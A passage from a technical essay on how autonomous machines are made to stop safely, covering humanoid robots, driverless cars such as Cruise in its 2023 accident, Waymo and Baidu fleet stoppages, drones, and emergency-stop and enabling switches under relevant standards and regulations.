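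In the training data, about 35 per cent of the evenly spaced states from the real runs were unsafe. If somebody pressed the button at a random moment in this task, the simulated robot would fall or hit something roughly one time in three, although Sun and colleagues describe such failures as "inherently rare".

The fallback controller seems to cause much of the problem, because it moves the arms to a fixed posture without taking account of the surroundings. That is a poor way to stop beside a conveyor. The researchers report that unsafe labels typically arose when the legs were standing still and the upper body hit something during the stop, and that the risk was highest while the robot was picking up or placing the object. A controller that first drew the arms back along a clear path might remove many of these unsafe states without any monitor. Since the legs were typically still, the results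 are mainly about arm collisions, and much less about the mid-stride falls that make humanoids a special case.

Falls did become a problem when the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation. The share of unsafe states rose from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, and the monitor recognised only 74.7 per cent of them, down from 88.8 per cent. The researchers explain that with more grip, abrupt braking tips the robot over the edges of its feet. A factory that lays a new floor may therefore have to validate the monitor again.

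Sun and colleagues want the monitor to trigger the fallback before the robot enters a state from which it cannot stop safely, much as Simplex has to switch while the brakes can still work. But the robot has to pass through such states to do this task. If the five test runs had the same mix of states as the training data, the monitor would have triggered a stop in about half of them. The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's switching logic. They suggest a recovery controller that would first steer the robot back to a state where it can stop safely, which sounds more useful than stopping it immediately.

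### The SIL 2 claim

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, but they are wrong. In simulation, their most cautious setting recognised 99.38 per cent of unsafe states but only 62.05 per cent of safe ones.

At that setting, the monitor misses 0.62 per cent of unsafe states. If the robot entered just one unsafe state an hour, the monitor would miss about 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The assumption of one an hour favours the monitor, because unsafe states make up a third of the samples in this task. To stay within the limit, the robot could enter an unsafe state only once in about 6,200 hours, or eight and a half months of continuous operation.

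A missed state does harm only if a stop command arrives while the robot is in it. Even if a command arrived during only one missed state in 100, the rate would still be about 60 times the limit. The real runs, in which 94.1 per cent of states were recognised, had nearly ten times as many misses as this simulated setting.

The 99 per cent may come from a different scale. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, has separate limits for safety functions needed no more than once a year, for which SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may qualify, but a robot that reaches into a conveyor all day does not. On either scale, the percentage would cover only the network's predictions, so the maker would still have to account for computer failures, software errors and failed stops that the monitor wrongly predicted would succeed.

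### Crouching, falling, wheels and distance

A humanoid that has stopped can crouch or sit down, which lowers its centre of mass. Once it rests on the ground or in a frame, someone can switch off the power without causing a fall. The safe state has then changed from active to passive, so it no longer depends on the battery. If crouching halves the height from which the 60 kg robot would fall, it also halves the energy of the fall, to about 235 joules. But crouching takes time and relies on the same balancing program as standing, so it works better as a second stage, after the robot has come to a standstill, than as the first response to an intruder.

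When that program fails, the robot will fall, and the remaining option is to make the fall less harmful. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists yielding mechanisms and fault-tolerant control among the current lines of research. Ding and colleagues cite work on controlled falling that dates back to 2002 and aims to limit damage to the robot. For a bystander, the direction of the fall matters more. A program that steers the fall should also run on separate hardware, or the fault that upset the robot's balance may disable the program too.

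For many jobs, a robot can have a humanoid upper body on a broad, heavy wheeled base instead of legs. It stays upright without power, so ordinary brakes and contactors can stop it. A robot that balances on two wheels falls without power, just as a walking one does. Even a robot with a broad base can tip over if it brakes too hard. Suppose it weighs 80 kg, its front wheels are 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass, and it holds a 10 kg load 80 cm in front of that centre. The load moves the combined centre of mass about 9 cm forward. If the combined centre is 80 cm above the floor, braking at 1.5 m/s² has the same effect as moving it another 12 cm forward, which is still behind the front wheels, so the robot stays up. At 3 m/s² the braking effect doubles and the robot tips over.

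Where the job does need legs, distance is the most dependable protection. If a robot 1.3 m tall hits the ground within 1.5 s of losing power, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 2.4 m before it lands. Adding the robot's height gives 3.7 m. If the light curtain stands that far from the robot's working area, plus allowances for the robot's forward motion and for outstretched arms, the robot will be on the floor before anyone is close enough for it to hit. The stop can then use contactors, and engineers can calculate the stop's PFHD as for any other machine.

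The drawbacks are that this takes up floor space and the robot falls at every stop. The robot could instead try to stand still first and lose power only if it failed to come to rest, but then a person could walk up to a robot that only its software keeps upright. A gate that stays locked until the robot has sat down would prevent this.

*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that humanoids should start working outside safety cages within 18 months, and that Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X already have large pre-orders. It gives no stopping distances. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told Koetsier that homes are the hardest setting, with children, pets, clutter and changing light. A living room has no space for a 3.7 m exclusion zone, so a home robot would have to be light and weak enough to fall on someone without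 injuring them. Few humanoids that can lift anything useful are likely to meet that requirement.

### Standards for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the standard most likely to address the gap. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO has sent it to committee members for comment. Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that a three-year timetable began in July 2025, which would mean publication around July 2028.

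The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, roughly 18 months earlier. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a buyers' guide checked five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots and found none published. Manufacturers can still sell humanoids in Europe during this period, but they will have to demonstrate the stop's safety without a standard written for it. A parallel European project, which DIN lists with a start date of January 2026, could later turn the ISO text into a European standard. Manufacturers would need a harmonised version to benefit from the presumption of conformity.

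The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For homes and shops, the more relevant standard is ISO 13482, on service robots, whose new edition was in final approval in September 2026. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it does not cover remotely driven humanoids, even though they fall just as easily. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, has not yet been written, although much of the protection depends on integration for now. Other documents cover robots with a statically stable base, including a separate ISO working draft that excludes balancing machines.

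China plans to develop standards faster and in more areas. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline in which the industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. The ministry also wants humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000. So in China, as in Europe, many of these robots may be at work before there are standards for stopping them.

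### The dispute at Figure AI

A lawsuit in California concerns an emergency stop for a humanoid robot. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's allegation that, in impact tests, a robot struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that another robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee standing beside it. He says he pressed for an emergency stop button to protect staff near the robots, and that the company at first cooperated but then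 largely abandoned the effort. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that the complaint describes employees working close to the robots without the required barriers or training.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The reports date from the weeks after the filing, before any court had tested either version.

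If the refrigerator incident happened as described, an emergency button would probably not have prevented it, because a punch is over before anyone can reach a button. Limits on the arm's speed and force, or a barrier, would have done more. A button would still help with a robot that kept hitting things. But if it simply cut the power, the robot might fall on the employee next to it, so the button would need to trigger a tested stop that keeps the robot balanced, or people would need to be far enough away. According to the complaint, Gruendel also told the chief engineer that Figure had to move staff away from the robots at once. On engineering grounds, that was the more urgent of his two requests.

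Gruendel could win without proving that any particular stop was inadequate, so the court may never rule on that question. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's analysis, explains that his claims rest on California's protections for employees who report hazards. He needs to show that he reasonably believed the robots were dangerous and that Figure dismissed him for reporting it. One of the California laws presumes retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, and the employer then has to rebut the presumption. Gruendel lost his job on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings.

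## Stopping driverless cars and drones

A driverless car stays upright when its power fails, but it may be in a place where stopping is dangerous. A drone in flight has no surface to rest on. After a failure, the software in either vehicle has to choose where to go, and it can choose wrongly even when every part works.

### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on

The minimal risk condition of a driverless car is the state in which it may end its journey after a failure. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, and a car standing in the fast lane of a motorway could satisfy the wording.

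A driverless car can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place such as the next exit or its depot. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), then a General Motors subsidiary with driverless taxis in San Francisco, gives the scale the company used to match these responses to faults.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Works until the end of the shift |
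| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| DS3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a secondary system while steering clear of places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

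Stopping in the lane is the least demanding kind of stop, but besides brakes the car needs working steering and some way of following the lane until it comes to rest. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 3 m/s² takes 10 s and 150 m to stop. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car whose wheels pointed straight ahead would drift 11 m sideways in that distance, or about three lanes.

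To pull over, the car must also detect what is beside and behind it. Suppose it slows to 15 m/s while a lorry behind it in the next lane is travelling at 25 m/s. If the lane change takes 4 s, the lorry gains 40 m, so the rear sensors must detect it from well beyond that distance. Near the kerb, the car's sensors must detect cyclists and parked cars, and the car needs an accurate map or a clear view of the road's edge.

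Driving on requires all of these functions for the longest time. Reaching an exit 2 km away at 20 m/s takes 100 s, ten times as long as stopping in the lane, and a second fault during the drive could leave the car with no control. If the backup system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it does so during the drive is about one in 360,000. Standing in a motorway lane for half an hour is almost certainly more dangerous, so driving on is the better choice as long as the backup really is independent.

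When the brake booster or power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can compensate by pressing the pedal harder or pulling harder on the wheel. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it has to be fail-operational. It needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply, and a second computer with enough sensors to follow the lane. Even the stop in state DS5 depends on backup components, because the failed main system can't carry it out.

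The scale ranks responses mainly by what the car can still do. It includes much less about what is around the car, which is what the software got wrong in Cruise's most serious accident.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

At 9.29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her pause in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 35 km/h without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

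The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis attached to Cruise's filing. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of the later point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The software sends brake and steering commands | 31 km/h |
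| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a brief stop | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Rising to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s | Differences between the wheels' rotation put the car in a degraded state | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m further on | 0 |

Exponent's own figures make it hard to accept its conclusion that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point where it later struck her. Braking firmly at 5 m/s² from 28 km/h would have stopped the car in a little over 6 m, and a half-second delay would have added about 4 m. Exponent also calculated, and Koopman stresses, that a brake command 0.78 s before impact, just as she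 landed, would have avoided contact.

The car did not brake earlier because its planner checked whether other road users would enter its own path, but not whether they would hit each other. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths the car predicted for them were already consistent with a collision, yet the car sped up from about 24 to 28 km/h in that time. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human would not have driven on afterwards without finding out what had happened.

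After the impact, the software had to classify the collision to determine how the car would stop. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

The collision detector calculated the point of impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying so low and close that the lidars (laser scanners) could detect only one raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. The software had stopped classifying her as a person, but this made no difference because the detector treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user.

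The car was already in the outermost lane, but there was a second error: its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept the position as a stopping place, and the car moved off to find another.

Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs, but never classified or tracked them. A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre by comparing wheel rotations, which showed that the car was not moving as it should, but not why. Without this check, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

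Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so a heartbeat or a self-test would have detected no problem. The car misjudged its surroundings, which is the kind of limitation that ISO 21448 addresses. The pull-over worked as designed, and it would often have been the right manoeuvre after a minor side collision.

A car that moves after running somebody over may kill them, which is worse than holding up traffic by staying put after a minor side collision. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone under the car. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. In this case, they had a connection to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over.

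There is a case for moving quickly, because stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the design. But collisions with people are rare, so a rule to wait after one would add very little to congestion. Waiting also lets rescuers decide whether to move the car. Rescuers arrived eight minutes after the Cruise crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the trapped woman.

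### The recall and the penalties

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise says a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the 2 October collision. The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but the report does not describe a general rule that the car must determine where people are before it moves.

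Cruise estimated that the old software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in 105 days. The accident happened after little more than five million miles. The chance of such a collision that early is about 5 per cent at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and 39 per cent at one per 10 million. The pessimistic end of the estimate is therefore easier to believe.

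California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, complaining that the company had not disclosed the second movement. The financial penalties also concerned what Cruise had told the authorities:

- The California Public Utilities Commission imposed $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay more.
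- The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, imposed $1.5 million under a two-year consent order, with a plan to improve the company's crash reporting.
- The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The company's report to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

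The penalties total about $2.1 million, and none of that was for the manoeuvre. The design error led to the recall and contributed to Cruise's decision, a week before the recall, to pause its driverless fleet, but a company that had reported the same error candidly would apparently have paid no penalty. This gives companies a much stronger reason to report accidents fully than to test beforehand how their vehicles behave after a collision.

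### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that several of Waymo's driverless taxis were stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had not broken down. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

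A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Waymo's post gives no figures for its staff, but suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so more staff alone might not have solved the problem. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped cars could do far more harm after an earthquake or during a fire.

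Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m., and Mission Local (2025) reports that its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. During the suspension, Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to its depots in waves. It then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. This is sensible because a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less reason to request guidance at each junction.

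Some of the stopped cars were also blocking one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Pulling over can also fail when many cars do it at once, because fifty cars in the same few streets may not all find the free stretch of kerb that one car usually would.

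The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. Police began receiving calls at 8.57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 vehicles. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads.

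Police reported no injuries and said the passengers got out safely. Passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reports that some hesitated to step into heavy traffic. Their hesitation was reasonable, because at 80 km/h, a driver who needs two to three seconds to react at night and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels between 85 and 108 m before stopping. A driver who notices the stationary car from any closer has to swerve, possibly toward a passenger on foot.

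Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause when these reports appeared. A voice message in one car mentioned a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation.

If they are right, the cars followed the same rule as the warehouse vehicle, which is to stop when a required signal disappears. That rule is correct in a warehouse but dangerous on a ring road. A car that has lost its network connection still has its sensors, brakes and steering, so it should be able to reach the side of the road. Stopping in the lane makes sense only when the car can no longer do anything safer.

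Ordinary reliability figures leave out failures that stop many cars at once, as well as design errors. If each of 100 cars broke down at random once a year and blocked a lane for half an hour, an average of 0.006 cars would be blocking a lane at any moment, and two would rarely do so at once. A fault in a shared server, network or software update can stop all 100 together. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few cars at a time and by testing how the fleet behaves when its servers become unavailable.

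### What road law requires

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the person ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, braking at no more than about 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on.

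At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in those ten seconds and another 163 m while braking. It therefore has to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after requesting help, possibly with the fault that prompted the request. A severe failure may shorten the wait, but the car still has to brake and steer.

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new rules, UN Regulation 185, cover cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs. Under the forum's usual procedure, they cannot take effect before about the beginning of 2027.

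The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries outside the treaty system behind Regulation 185, including the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the proposal. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Countries that voted for the regulation have to start their own rule-making but may decide not to adopt it.

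UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the package as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. A safety case suits the choice between stopping, pulling over and driving on, because no fixed manoeuvre is right in every place. It also leaves much to the approval authority, because an inspector can measure whether a car brakes at 4 m/s² but has to judge whether the manufacturer has given enough thought to people who may be under the car.

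The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires authorised vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle can ask a person to take over, it must also respond safely when the person fails to do so. Most of this depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The standard would have been demanding in the Cruise accident, because a careful driver would have got out to look.

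California has the most specific rules on what happens after a stop. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since driverless testing became legal in the state in 2018. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* says the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July.

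*New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials may also issue electronic geofencing orders to manage where the cars go. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must give first responders a plan that explains how to remove a vehicle from the road. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

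These rules would have helped officials keep the streets clear during the power cut, but they would have done little for the pedestrian under the Cruise car, which moved off after 0.05 s. The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars, so a backlog like Waymo's could form without breaching it.

China regulates driverless taxis mainly through pilot schemes, local rules and trial guidelines. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas if there is at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, the 100 cars in Wuhan would have had at least 34 officers, but the officers could have done nothing if the connection had failed. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, reports that China stopped issuing new permits nationwide on 29 April in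 response to the Wuhan stoppage, though a single article for investors is weak evidence of a national measure. A permit freeze would limit how many cars the next stoppage could affect, but it would not change what a car does when it loses its connection.

### Return, landing and flight termination

A drone that loses its control link or runs low on power can usually respond in three ways, each needing fewer working parts than the one before.

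Return-to-home is the drone's equivalent of driving on. The drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. This requires working motors and flight control, a reliable position and enough charge. Suppose a drone that flies at 15 m/s in still air travels 3 km with an 8 m/s wind behind it. The outward flight takes 130 s, but the return against the wind takes 429 s. If the drone turned back after using half its charge on the outward flight, it would not get home. The preset height must also clear every building and crane on the way.

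A controlled landing on the spot needs much less energy and can work without a satellite position, although the drone may then drift with the wind. It is a good safe state over a field, but over a road or a crowd it can endanger people below, so the drone needs a sensor that can find a clear place. That sensor may not be working if the drone is landing because of a sensor failure.

Flight termination ends the flight deliberately, typically by cutting the motors, with or without a parachute. It is the only response that still works when the flight controller is steering the drone the wrong way. A 4 kg drone that falls from 100 m while flying at 15 m/s hits the ground after 4.5 s, about 68 m further on, with more than 4,000 joules. Air resistance would reduce the distance and the energy. A parachute that slows the descent to 5 m/s cuts the vertical impact energy to 50 joules, but the drone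 then takes 20 s to come down and drifts 160 m in an 8 m/s wind, which makes the landing place much less certain.

European rules deal with this uncertainty by reserving space. *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, compiled by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), divides that space into zones. The drone normally stays within its flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds this, where the operator can still correct a deviation, and the two together form the operational volume. A risk buffer outside the operational volume is reserved for a drone that is out of control. A common starting point is a ground buffer as wide as the drone's flight height, which would be 100 m here. That is wide enough for the falling drone but not for the one under the parachute.

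Containment means keeping the drone out of the areas beyond the buffer. It matters because an operator may have approval to fly over an empty quarry next to a busy town. SORA, the risk assessment for drone flights in Europe's medium-risk "specific" category, requires containment. The United Kingdom uses the same method, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *COR* sets out the lowest level of robustness. That level requires either that no probable single failure can take the drone out of its operational volume or that the probability of leaving it is below one in 1,000 per flight hour.

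The rules are stricter where the neighbouring area carries a much higher risk. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* reproduces the requirements that no single failure of the drone or any supporting system may take the drone outside the ground risk buffer, and that software whose errors could do so must follow an accepted development standard. Many applicants meet this with a flight termination system, which must be fully separate from the autopilot. If the two share a satellite receiver, one false position can send the drone over the town while both systems locate it above the quarry.

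The current version, SORA 2.5, assumes that a drone leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system then fails to stop it in 10 per cent of cases, according to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025). Together these give one flyaway per 10,000 flight hours. A separate EASA document puts a termination system's failure probability at one in 100 per flight hour. This is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent figure, which is the probability of failure each time the system is needed.

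The Dutch association of professional drone operators (DCRO) considers the first assumption far too pessimistic. Its *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) draws on records from large operators and manufacturers going back to 2011 and estimates that drones leave the volume about once every 100,000 flight hours. For 1,000 drones that each fly 200 hours a year, SORA's assumptions give 200 departures and 20 flyaways annually. The association's rate would give two departures a year and, with the same termination system, one flyaway every five years.

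A hundredfold gap is too large to put down only to the association's interest in lighter requirements and to its members, who may not have recorded drones that strayed a few metres over the line and came back. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA's assumptions as meant to be credible and conservative across a wide range of operations. One in 1,000 is a reasonable starting point for a new model with no record, but it is much harder to defend for an established model whose manufacturer has the flight hours to prove the lower rate. About 300,000 hours without a departure would support one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

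A termination system also adds a risk, because it can bring down a healthy drone. If it triggered by mistake once in 1,000 hours, it would bring down healthy drones as often as drones stray under SORA's assumptions. That would also be ten times as often as it failed to stop a drone from flying away.

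## Giving people the means to intervene

Automatic stops respond only to hazards that a designer foresaw. If the warehouse vehicle starts to push a full rack over, it may keep going because its scanner detects nobody in the zone and every self-test passes. Only a person who happens to be watching will recognise the danger. That person needs a control within reach and enough time to use it. A manufacturer can supply the control, but the time available depends on the hazard and is often too short.

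### Emergency-stop buttons

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. It must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

The standard also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the effects. This is easy to achieve on the warehouse vehicle, which is safe when it stands still. On a robot that lifts patients, the designer has to make sure the button triggers the right response, because a visitor who presses it cannot be expected to know whether the arms will hold or let go.

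Under both the Machinery Regulation and ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and cannot replace them. An engineer can calculate the button's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), but not that of the person who has to notice the danger and press it. A worker pinned against a rack by the front of the vehicle cannot reach a button at the back.

The designer must also decide which machines each button stops. The standard calls this the button's span of control. In a hall with 50 vehicles, a button on one vehicle's chassis stops only that vehicle, and someone has to reach it while it is moving. A wall button that stops all 50 is quicker to reach, but people may hesitate to halt the whole warehouse. A reasonable compromise is to give each aisle or zone a button that stops only the vehicles there.

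The general section on stopping in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, including its emergency-stop rules, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. Separate braking rules replace it, and they give the stop control to a driver. The general section would still cover an arm mounted on the warehouse vehicle. For driving, the law provides for a human stop mainly through a remote supervisory function. The maker should still fit stop buttons to the chassis, because a bystander has no access to the supervisor's screen.

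A portable button that is unplugged or out of range can look exactly like one that works. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the new edition of the button standard, adds an annex on illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active.

### Three-position enabling switches

Programmers and repair workers sometimes have to stand beside a robot while it moves. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a Japanese survey from the 1970s in which a third of robot injuries involved programming. An enabling switch, usually built into the hand-held control unit, lets the robot move only while the worker holds the switch.

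Early enabling switches had two positions and stopped the robot only when released. But many people grip harder when they are frightened, as Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* explains. A three-position switch therefore lets the robot move only in the middle position, so letting go or squeezing harder stops it. ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, a copy of a manufacturer's guide, quotes this requirement from the American robot standard R15.06.

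According to OSHA, workers use the enabling switch in manual mode, in which the robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s. This speed limit matters as much as the switch, because the arm keeps moving while the worker reacts. If a worker takes half a second to clench or let go, the arm moves 12.5 cm before it begins to stop. At 2 m/s, it would move a metre.

The switch needs protection against its own faults too. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* describes two input channels that may disagree for up to one second. Comparing the channels can reveal a broken contact, but not that someone has taped the switch in its middle position.

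The Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for work that requires an open guard or a disabled protective device. The selected mode must lock out all other modes, allow hazardous movement only while someone keeps a control pressed, reduce the risk (for instance by limiting speed), and prevent anyone from starting a movement by acting on a sensor. Under the last condition, the worker who cleaned a reflector while the robot was in automatic mode could not have restarted it that way.

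### Wireless stops and lost links

A wireless stop button that transmitted only when pressed would be useless with a flat battery, and nobody would know. The button unit therefore sends a heartbeat, and the machine stops when valid messages cease. The draft second edition of IEC 62745, which refers to ISO 13850 for emergency stops, calls this a passive stop. The draft dates from November 2025, with publication planned for June 2027. It contains several other requirements:

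- Each safety-related function must reach at least PL c with a category 3 structure, or SIL 1 with tolerance of one fault.
- When the link returns, hazardous movement may restart only after a deliberate action. The machine must first receive a neutral message that contains no movement command, so a joystick that someone was still pushing when the link dropped cannot set it moving.
- The wireless button must not be the machine's only emergency stop.

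PL c permits up to three times as many dangerous failures per hour as PL d. That rate is acceptable for a supplementary stop but too high for the stop that normally protects people from the vehicle.

Radio controls typically wait about 500 ms for a valid message, according to Hoist Magazine's *Failsafe remotes*. The warehouse vehicle rolls 75 cm in that time. A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes more needless stops during brief interference. HMS Networks, which supplies industrial networking equipment, warns in *New EU Machinery Regulation* that safety messages can fail to arrive reliably in fleets of several hundred machines and that unstable links can cause significant downtime. If each of 300 vehicles lost its link once in ten hours, staff would have to restart 30 vehicles an hour. At two minutes each, the restarts would occupy one person full-time.

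A warehouse vehicle that loses its link should stand still, but a patient lift must also keep supporting the patient.

### What the remote supervisor must see and command

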